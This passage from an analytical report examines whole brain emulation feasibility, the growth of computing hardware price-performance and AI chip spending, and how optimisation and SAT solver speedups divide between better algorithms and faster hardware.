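The difficulty was the volume of tissue to be scanned. A human brain contains 1.4 × 10²¹ such voxels, and a microscope that captured a million a second would have taken about 200 years to scan ten cubic millimetres. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that microscopes with 1,000 electron beams, each capturing a million voxels a second, might be available within ten years. A thousand of these machines could scan a human brain in under four years, provided that only a tenth of it needed the full resolution. Progress has been slower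 than that. A current project on mouse tissue uses microscopes with 91 beams, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, puts the best sustained rates at 100 to 200 million voxels a second. Speeds have still risen more than a hundredfold in 18 years, which is about the pace of Moore's law.

### Which technology would arrive last

The order in which the technologies arrive affects how abrupt the transition would be. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random futures to explore this. For each one, the model draws a required level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for computing power that eventually levels off. In the model, serious scanning research starts within 30 years and takes about a decade. The time needed for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a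 working model is much less certain. Emulation arrives once the computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the simulated futures that achieved brain emulation, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064. In a fifth of all simulated futures, computers never became good enough.

If hardware comes last, society gets a warning, because researchers will already have emulated mice or monkeys and it will be clear that a human emulation needs only more computing power. The first human emulation will also be expensive. Sandberg calculated how many emulations $1 million could run on the day the first becomes possible, since emulations start to compete with human workers at about $1 million each. When hardware is the limit, $1 million runs between a thousandth of an emulation and one.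 When neuroscience comes last, the result is another hardware overhang, with neuroscience as the missing software. The breakthrough may follow decades of apparent stagnation, and computers may by then be so cheap that $1 million runs hundreds of emulations at once, or billions in the model's extreme cases.

The percentages depend heavily on the computing data. With an older dataset, neuroscience came last in 51% of cases and hardware in only 32%. *Computing Cost Floor Soon* objects that the model makes computing costs approach an absolute floor by about 2040. Sandberg tried a curve with no floor, but it followed the slower long-run trend instead of the recent rapid one, so the median moved later, to 2115, and hardware nearly always came last. He also left out storage because he expected it would very likely be sufficient many years before processing was. The memory shortage described above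 contradicts that assumption and would delay the hardware date. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The model is better evidence for the link between order and abruptness than for any particular order.

### Maps of worm, fly and mouse brains

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have completed connectomes only for small animals. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. The data volumes for the worm and the fly are calculated for voxels 10 nanometres on each side.

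| Sample | Neurons | Image data | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole body (1986) | 300 | 4 to 12 terabytes | 15 years for the project |
| Adult fruit fly, brain (2024) | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) | 120,000 | Over 1,000 terabytes | Unfinished, with 1,700 nerve fibres checked by January 2025 |

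Most of the labour is proofreading, in which people correct places where software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took 11 hours of human work. The FlyWire project, which produced the 2024 fly connectome, cut this to about 19 minutes by having software make the first attempt.

The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project. According to the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre that took part, the work lasted seven years and traced about four kilometres of nerve fibre and half a billion synapses. The team also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare the cells' activity with their connections. A similar cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread 104.

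Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm's brain cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the human figure to $86 billion. These calculations assume that neurons cost the same to map in every species, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

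E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a rival mapping method, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost. Its breakdown for one mouse brain, adapted from a Wellcome Trust report, is $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. By these figures the share is between 86% and 95%, so the claim is slightly too strong, but labour is still most of the cost. Proofreading a human brain at the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on the cortex sample would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

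AI can remove most of this labour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest software makes about a tenth as many important errors as earlier methods, which brings the cost of proofreading close to that of imaging. E11 Bio's method gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match fragments of the same cell across gaps.

Software cannot cut, stain or image the tissue, however. The 2026 memo calculates that electron microscopes of today's speed would need 190,000 machine-years to image one human brain, at a cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it up to 24 times in each direction, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. The memo estimates that if engineers could combine the best gels with the fastest optics, one human brain would take 16,000 machine-years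 and about $4 billion. So far, the fastest machines lack the resolution to trace every neuron.

### The data from one human brain

The MICrONS sample gives a simple way to estimate how much storage a human scan would need. One cubic millimetre produced a little over one petabyte, or 10¹⁵ bytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The calculation is:

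1.2 million mm³ × 1 petabyte per mm³ = 1.2 million petabytes = 1.2 zettabytes

This agrees well with other estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom cite one zettabyte, and Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for voxels 10 nanometres on each side.

The market research firm IDC estimated that the world's installed storage could hold 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and forecast growth of about 19% a year. At that rate, the total would be around 19 zettabytes in 2026. One raw scan of a human brain would fill about 6% of it, or up to 15% by the highest estimate.

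But nobody would need to keep all the images. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed extracting the wiring from each batch of slices and then discarding the images. Researchers could keep the slices in case they need to look again. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce 1.2 zettabytes to about 9 exabytes, or 0.05% of the world's storage. The extracted wiring takes only a few petabytes. Storage therefore adds to the cost of emulation but is unlikely to determine when it arrives.

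Storage capacity per dollar is growing more slowly than it used to. Sandberg and Bostrom found that it grew tenfold every 3.5 years for discs between 1980 and 2005. The cloud storage company Backblaze paid about 11 cents a gigabyte for its drives in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, an eightfold improvement in 13 years. The earlier trend would have given about a 5,000-fold improvement. Even when capacity was growing quickly, the time a disc takes to find a piece of data improved far more slowly, by a factor of ten in about 29 years.

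### The functional data that scans lack

The roundworm is the best test of which factor limits brain emulation. It has 300 neurons, so any laptop can run a simple model of them. The scanned images fit on a few discs, and researchers have had the worm's connectome for 40 years. If computing power, storage and scanning resolution were enough, someone would have emulated the worm long ago. Yet the most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the animal's zigzag crawl and a few other behaviours, and it cannot learn because its synapses are fixed.

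A connectome shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly or in what way they affect one another. Electron microscopes capture the shape of a synapse but almost none of its chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate worm neurons one at a time and measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

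Wiring alone can still explain a good deal. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues used the connectome to build a model of the fly brain with more than 127,000 highly simplified neurons. It had one adjustable number for the strength of all synapses, which they set using a known feeding response to sugar. Of 164 predictions tested by experiment, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. That is impressive for such a crude model, but these behaviors involve short chains from a sensation to a movement. The simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and their connections never change.

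Learning is harder to reproduce. Synapses change over minutes, hours and days, influenced by hormones, sleep and gene activity. To work out the rules governing these changes, researchers would like to observe the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods that show enough molecular detail destroy the tissue. According to the 2026 memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might think coherently for a while and then become less like the original person, much as long-term drug use can alter someone's personality.

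No one has yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and sample them twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes cannot see single cells much deeper than a millimetre. More money buys more microscopes for dead tissue, but it does not remove this limit on recording living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the rules to mammals.

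Experimental data is the limiting factor for now, as the 2025 summary also concludes. Computing is further along. Dueweke (2025) reports that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has simulated a whole mouse cortex in detail, neuron by neuron, although nobody has a mouse cortex connectome on which to base the simulation. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so the data shortage doesn't prove that the problem is unusually deep, and a much larger effort might make quick progress.

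This puts the field closer to Sandberg's abrupt scenario than his percentages suggest, but computers are not yet cheap enough for a large overshoot. The memo estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly because of memory, which would cost $400 million at $20,000 per chip. If neuroscience took another 30 years and hardware costs halved every two years, the hardware for one emulation would cost about $12,000 when it first worked, and $1 million would buy enough for about 80.

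The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human emulation is probably a few decades away. Advanced AI may well arrive before then. It could speed up tracing and modelling enormously, but tissue would still need weeks of chemical preparation, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before using it on a human brain. The memo concludes that even with superintelligent help, the work would take at least six months and more likely over a year. Emulation is therefore more likely to follow an intelligence explosion than to start one.

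### Why trained AI needs no brain scans

AI developers do not need the missing neuroscience. Training uses no brain measurements, so a sharper microscope would not improve a language model. Discoveries about the brain could still suggest better algorithms, but by the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

Training an AI model requires little disc storage. A training set of 15 trillion fragments of text, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, about 6% of the data from the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At Backblaze's 2022 price, the drives would cost less than $1,000. Video and images take up far more space, but the discs still cost little compared with the chips that process the data.

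The memory attached to the chips is much scarcer. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, so holding it takes at least seven chips with 288 gigabytes each. During training, developers commonly store about 16 bytes per parameter to keep track of the adjustments, which raises the minimum to 56 chips. The chips must also move data between memory and processor fast enough to keep the processor busy. If memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, growth in FLOP per dollar will overstate how much faster chips train or run models.

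## How fast computing hardware has improved

Kurzweil's $1,000 forecast failed because computing power per dollar did not keep doubling every year. Economists and research groups have since measured its growth rate for ordinary computers over a century and a half and for AI chips over the past decade.

### The cost of computation since the nineteenth century

The longest series comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which gathers prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to microprocessors, and compares them with a person working by hand. One unit of computer power is that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For early machines, the index depends only on addition time. For machines built between the Second World War and the 1970s, it uses a formula that also covers memory and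 other features, and for modern ones it uses timed benchmark programs. The series leaves out most improvements in software, so it mainly measures hardware.

By this index, computers became between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times as powerful as manual calculation, depending on the standard used. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), puts growth over the twentieth century at 30% to 35% a year. But efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, so nearly all of the trillionfold gain came in the following 60 years, at an average of more than 50% a year.

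Nordhaus's data fit poorly with Kurzweil's smooth curve, in which computing per dollar was already doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950. The two records can agree only if most of that growth came in the 1940s, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Nordhaus's data look more like one change of technology followed by fast growth than like a law that has operated throughout history.

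Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022 by matching release prices to industry benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. CPU performance had risen about a hundredfold since 2000, or roughly 22% a year, compared with 41% for a quantity that doubles every two years. The time needed to finish a single task fell more slowly after about 2005, but the number of tasks a chip could finish in an hour kept rising at the old rate until about 2015, because manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip. The benchmarks mostly cover high-end servers, so the figures may not hold for laptops and phones.

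### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

The slowdown of 2005 had a physical cause. Until then, engineers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that a chip's power consumption depends on its area and not on how many transistors it holds. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, so twice as many fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4. If the voltage also falls by 1.4 and the frequency rises by 1.4, each transistor uses half as much power. The chip then has twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, and gets no hotter.

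Around 2004, chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, because at lower voltages transistors leak too much current when they are supposed to be off. At the same voltage and clock speed, each new transistor uses only about 30% less power than the old one, so a chip with twice as many draws about 40% more. Clock speeds stalled soon afterwards, and most further gains had to come from doing more things at once.

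Moore's law outlived Dennard scaling, but it too has weakened. Nvidia's leading AI chip had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016 (the P100) and 208 billion in 2024 (the B200). That is a 13.6-fold increase in eight years, compared with 16-fold for a doubling every two years. But the B200 consists of two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, joined in one package. The number of transistors per square millimetre grew more slowly, rising about fourfold between the P100 and the H100 of 2022, a doubling every three years. Each die of the B200 holds only 30% more transistors than an H100.

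### Price, energy and memory of AI chips

Stalled clock speeds have slowed AI less than most software. Training consists mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so thousands of slow circuits can share the work. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first designed for video games, already worked this way.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch multiplied sales of 24 kinds of chip by their specified performance and divided the total by inflation-adjusted spending. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation provide little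 data for estimating a trend, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in volume in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as much computation. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. Studies with other samples found lower rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that cost-effectiveness doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year, and a later analysis found 30%. All of these rates are fairly close to Moore's law.

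Energy efficiency has improved at a similar or slightly slower rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling every 2.7 years means growth of only about 29% a year. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies growth of about 32% a year.

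Chips' memory speed has improved much less than their arithmetic speed. The P100 could read 0.7 terabytes a second from its memory and the B200 can read 8, an 11-fold gain, while arithmetic at 16-bit precision became about 100 times faster. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. It matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip must then reread the model's parameters for each small piece of text it produces.

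Across the industry, however, memory has recently kept up with arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, at least as fast as their computing capacity. A separate index listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which also counts memory and communication between chips, shows that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP per dollar may therefore have understated recent progress in hardware for running models, though it overstated earlier progress.

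### Specialised circuits, shorter numbers and Huang's law

AI chips have improved faster than CPUs partly because designers gave up generality. The V100, which succeeded the P100 in 2017, introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step. It had 38% more transistors than the P100 but was about six times faster at 16-bit arithmetic, a larger gain than manufacturing advances could have produced in one year.

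Hardware has also become faster by using shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies numbers with fewer digits needs fewer transistors, and the numbers take less time to move, so halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. AI developers found that neural networks still work despite the rounding errors. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and going from 32 to 4 makes computation about eight times faster. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further", so this gain cannot be repeated.

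By Epoch AI's count, raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and lower precision. Including those gains, performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. If the two figures cover comparable chips, ordinary progress in chips accounts for about 40% of the improvement (log 1.2 ÷ log 1.6), and specialised design and shorter numbers account for the rest.

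In 2018, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia's GPUs were 25 times faster than five years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have predicted a tenfold gain. A tenfold gain in five years requires doubling every 18 months, while doubling every two years gives a 5.7-fold gain. People now use "Huang's law" for the weaker claim that GPU performance more than doubles every two years.

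Whether Huang's law holds depends on what counts as a chip. The weaker version of the law says that speed more than doubles every two years. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose from 125 trillion to about 2,250 trillion operations a second. That is an 18-fold gain in seven years, or 2.3-fold every two years, which is fast enough for the weaker version. But the B200 has two dies, each only nine times as fast as a V100. Speed per die therefore rose 1.9-fold every two years, just short of both the weaker version and Moore's law. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports a similar result for AI hardware in general. Huang's original pace would have produced a 91-fold gain in those seven years. The B200 comes close to that only for developers who can use 4-bit numbers, which make it another four times as fast.

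Huang's law therefore describes Nvidia's products fairly well but is a poor guide to the future. Adding tensor cores was a one-time improvement, and numerical precision can't be reduced much further. Designers can still join more dies in each package, but buyers pay for the extra silicon and the electricity it uses.

### Cheaper computing and higher spending

The total supply of AI computing power has grown much faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could perform as many operations. Strictly, 3.3 is the annual growth rate of quarterly sales, but when sales grow steadily, the total supply soon grows at the same rate.

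Total computing grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and computing per dollar by a factor of 1.49, so spending must have grown by a factor of about 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for 33% of the growth (log 1.49 / log 3.3) and higher spending for the other 67%. The share from cheaper computing ranges from 26% to 42% across the confidence interval for growth in computing per dollar.

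The table applies the same division to shorter periods and to the largest individual projects. The single-year rows use Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures.

| What grew | Period | Computing power, per year | Computing per dollar, per year | Spending, per year | Share from cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | Trend from 2022 to 2025 | 3.3× | 1.49× | 2.2× | 33% |
| AI chips sold | 2023 to 2024 | 3.8× | 1.23× | 3.1× | 15% |
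| AI chips sold | 2024 to 2025 | 3.1× | 1.91× | 1.6× | 57% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 1.25× | 2.0× | 24% |
| Frontier training runs | Since 2020 | 5× | 1.43× | 3.5× | 22% |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in computing power in the rush that followed ChatGPT's release, when buyers spent three times as much as the year before on chips that were barely more cost-effective. Some of that increase is an artefact, because Epoch AI's data on several manufacturers begin only in 2024. Nvidia's compute revenue, which Epoch AI takes from the company's accounts, grew 2.6-fold over about the same period. Better technology then contributed more than half of the growth in 2025, as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. The yearly shares vary too much to show a trend.

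Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computing per dollar has therefore improved 1.43-fold a year. This agrees well with separate measurements from chip prices, which makes both figures somewhat more credible. The exact rate for recent years is less certain, since Kaplan has disclosed that outside estimates of the compute used to train Claude models were typically too high.

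Spending explains almost four-fifths of the growth in the computing power used for training runs, but not all of the money went on bigger machines. Epoch AI's study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found that the performance of the leading machines grew only 2.5-fold a year. The computing power used for training runs grew twice as fast, so developers must also have trained for longer or used more of each machine. Neither can continue for many years. If a run takes too long, rivals with newer chips will have surpassed the model by the time it is finished.

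The hardware improvement behind the old argument from Moore's law therefore accounts for the smaller part of the growth in training compute. If spending on training had stayed constant while price-performance improved by 49% a year, training compute would have taken 17 years to grow a thousandfold. At its actual growth rate of five times a year, it takes a little over four years.

### What could slow the growth

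Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers' transition between two generations of Nvidia chips.

**Power.** The AI chips in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Including servers, cooling and buildings roughly doubles that figure. More efficient chips do not reduce total power use, because a dollar's worth of new chips uses about as much electricity as a dollar's worth of old ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. If earlier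 trends held, the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts.

Plans for the largest sites suggest slower growth. The largest in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean capacity doubling about every 11 months instead of every seven. A gigawatt site takes around two years to build, so any unexpected larger site would already need to be under construction to be ready by then.

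**Fabrication.** Almost all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. These firms must expand together, and the slowest limits how many chips reach customers. Such delays would slow the chip technology and chip production loops in the intelligence explosions that Davidson and colleagues describe.

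In late 2025, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside the chip package, was perhaps the tightest constraint. Only three companies make most of it. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, account for about 13%, so even if Moore's law made them free, the components would cost only about an eighth less. Cheaper AI computing now depends more on memory makers than on shrinking the processor's transistors.

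Spending on computing infrastructure has grown too fast to continue at the same pace for long. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If it grew 2.2-fold a year and GDP stayed the same, it would reach about 7% of GDP after two years and 15% after three. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on lenders and investors.

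Those investors have since become more nervous. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that shares in chip makers lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), cited worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make new capital more expensive, though they don't cancel orders for chips. So far, AI developers have kept buying. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a case study published in August, before share prices fell, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

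*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on growth in AI computing. If these limits keep spending from growing faster than the economy, growth in AI computing will fall towards the rate at which price-performance improves, perhaps 30% to 50% a year.

The laws of physics set a more distant limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The B200 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. If such an operation erases around 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum energy. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, reaching the minimum would take about 35 years. Today's kind of transistor will stop improving well before then, because it needs far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably. Further gains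 may require a new technology of the kind Kurzweil expected, and no candidate is yet in large-scale production.

### Hardware supply and machine intelligence

All these series measure the hardware that was available. Most use the peak speed on a specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach, and the sales figures include chips that buyers have not yet installed. The series also do not show how the computing was divided among training, experiments and customers. A better measurement of supply would correct those errors, but it would not show how much intelligence the hardware produced.

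The wider economy shows that cheap computing alone does not guarantee results. Coyle and Hampton examined why productivity has grown slowly in many countries since the mid-2000s. They found that computing kept getting cheaper throughout the slowdown, and concluded that computational power is "in no way the binding constraint". They blamed a lack of the investment and reorganisation needed to go with the computers. AI research may be different, since it uses computing far more intensively than an ordinary business does.

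The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing AI models. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability had gained six points a year. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of fivefold a year to training compute across both periods, so growth in training compute does not by itself explain the faster progress.

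Reasoning models use a new training method, but they also use much more computing power for each answer, which the recent growth in chips made affordable. Their advance could therefore be credited to better algorithms or to cheap hardware. To separate the two effects, researchers need to hold the hardware fixed and change only the program.

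## Comparisons of old and new algorithms on the same hardware

For many ordinary computing problems, researchers can run an old program and a new one on the same computer, and the ratio of the running times is the algorithmic gain. Running one unchanged program on an old computer and a new one gives the hardware gain. The two gains multiply, so their logarithms can be used to divide the credit between them.

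People often cite such comparisons as proof that algorithms typically improve faster than hardware. In 2010, a council of scientists that advises the US president argued in *Designing a Digital Future* that in many areas, gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

### The 43-million-fold gain

The council gave figures for only a few planning problems. Its main example came from linear programming, which finds the quantities, such as how much of each product to make, that give the best total within fixed limits. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, had described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

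The measurement behind this claim appears in a talk by Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. The problem had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On a single Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of the commercial solver CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Nobody measured the 82 years, which seem to be the 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to account for slower hardware. The underlying method was the one George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain came from implementing it far more efficiently.

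Speedups on typical problems were much smaller. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier test by Bixby's group on 677 linear programs. Software improvements between 1997 and 2001 made them 2.3 times faster to solve on average, and more than 20 times faster for the largest models. The planning problem became 91 times faster to solve between 1997 and 2003. Bixby had credited machines and algorithms with a 1,000-fold speedup each for linear programming in general. By 2015, he saw little further progress in the algorithms since 2004.

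The size of a gain also depends on how researchers calculate it. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. Bixby combined the improvements between successive versions of CPLEX and found that it became 29,530 times faster between 1991 and 2007. Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found an average speedup of 68 times. The time limit of 30,000 seconds probably explains most of the difference. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit, and a direct comparison does not count any time it would have needed beyond it.

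Bixby added later gains from a rival solver, Gurobi, to reach a total of 1.1 million by 2015. He calculated that new software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a new machine. With Lodi's figure for the years to 2007, the two would be roughly equal. Lodi's figure is probably too low, but Bixby had a reason to prefer a high one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that he was chief executive of the company that sells Gurobi.

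### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues compared the best of several solvers from around 2001 with the best from around 2020, so they had no single product to promote. To measure the speedup from hardware, they ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern Intel i7, which was about 20 times faster. They then ran old and new solvers on the i7, where the new ones solved linear programs about nine times faster and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster.

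The table divides the credit in each case. Bixby's hardware figure for mixed-integer programs is the one implied by his factor of 400.

| Problems | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning problem | 1988 to 2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 61% |
| Linear programs (Bixby) | 1987 to 2001 | 1,000× | 1,000× | 50% |
| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001 to 2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
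| Mixed-integer programs (Bixby) | 1991 to 2015 | 2,800× | 1.1 million× | 64% |
| Mixed-integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001 to 2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |

Even in the famous 43-million-fold speedup, algorithms account for only 61% of the gain when it is measured in doublings. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000, or about 15 doublings, while faster hardware contributed a factor of 1,000, or about ten.

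The averages leave out the problems on which software mattered most. Of the 240 problems in the newest mixed-integer collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve them. No speed-up can be calculated for these problems because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. If researchers count each failure as having taken the full time limit, the gain is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Such choices may help explain why *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a range of a thousandfold to a millionfold for the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s.

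More computing power would have helped the old solvers little. Across all the collections, they solved only 14 problems that took between two hours and 24, so giving them 12 times as long made little difference. Software was the limiting factor because of how these programs work. A solver first ignores the requirement that answers be whole numbers. If the answer is 3.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one case with at most three trucks and another with at least four, then repeats the process within each case. The number of cases can grow exponentially. A faster computer gets through them sooner, but better software eliminates most of them in advance. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 cases in 32 hours on the Pentium III, while a new one on the i7 needed only one case and 2.67 seconds.

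### A contest between old and new SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared progress in hardware with progress in algorithms. SAT, or satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

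The new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, while the old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93. New software therefore won narrowly on average. The result was a tie when a team got credit for every problem that any of its members solved:

| Problems solved by at least one of three solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 87 | 124 |
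| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 124 | 198 |

Better software alone increased the number of problems solved by 37, as did better hardware alone, but the two together increased it by 111. These counts depend on how many problems of each difficulty were in the set, so they don't prove that better software and better hardware made each other more effective. The results for individual solvers show more clearly that the benefit of a faster computer depends heavily on the program it runs. Twenty years of hardware progress helped Grasp, the oldest solver, solve only three more problems, but helped MapleSat19, the newest, solve 118 more.

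### Chess and other fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records for SAT, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would mean that algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the total improvement. This estimate is rough because the causes were hard to separate. In factoring, for example, the record grew by 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on records also grew about 10,000-fold, and Grace could not tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

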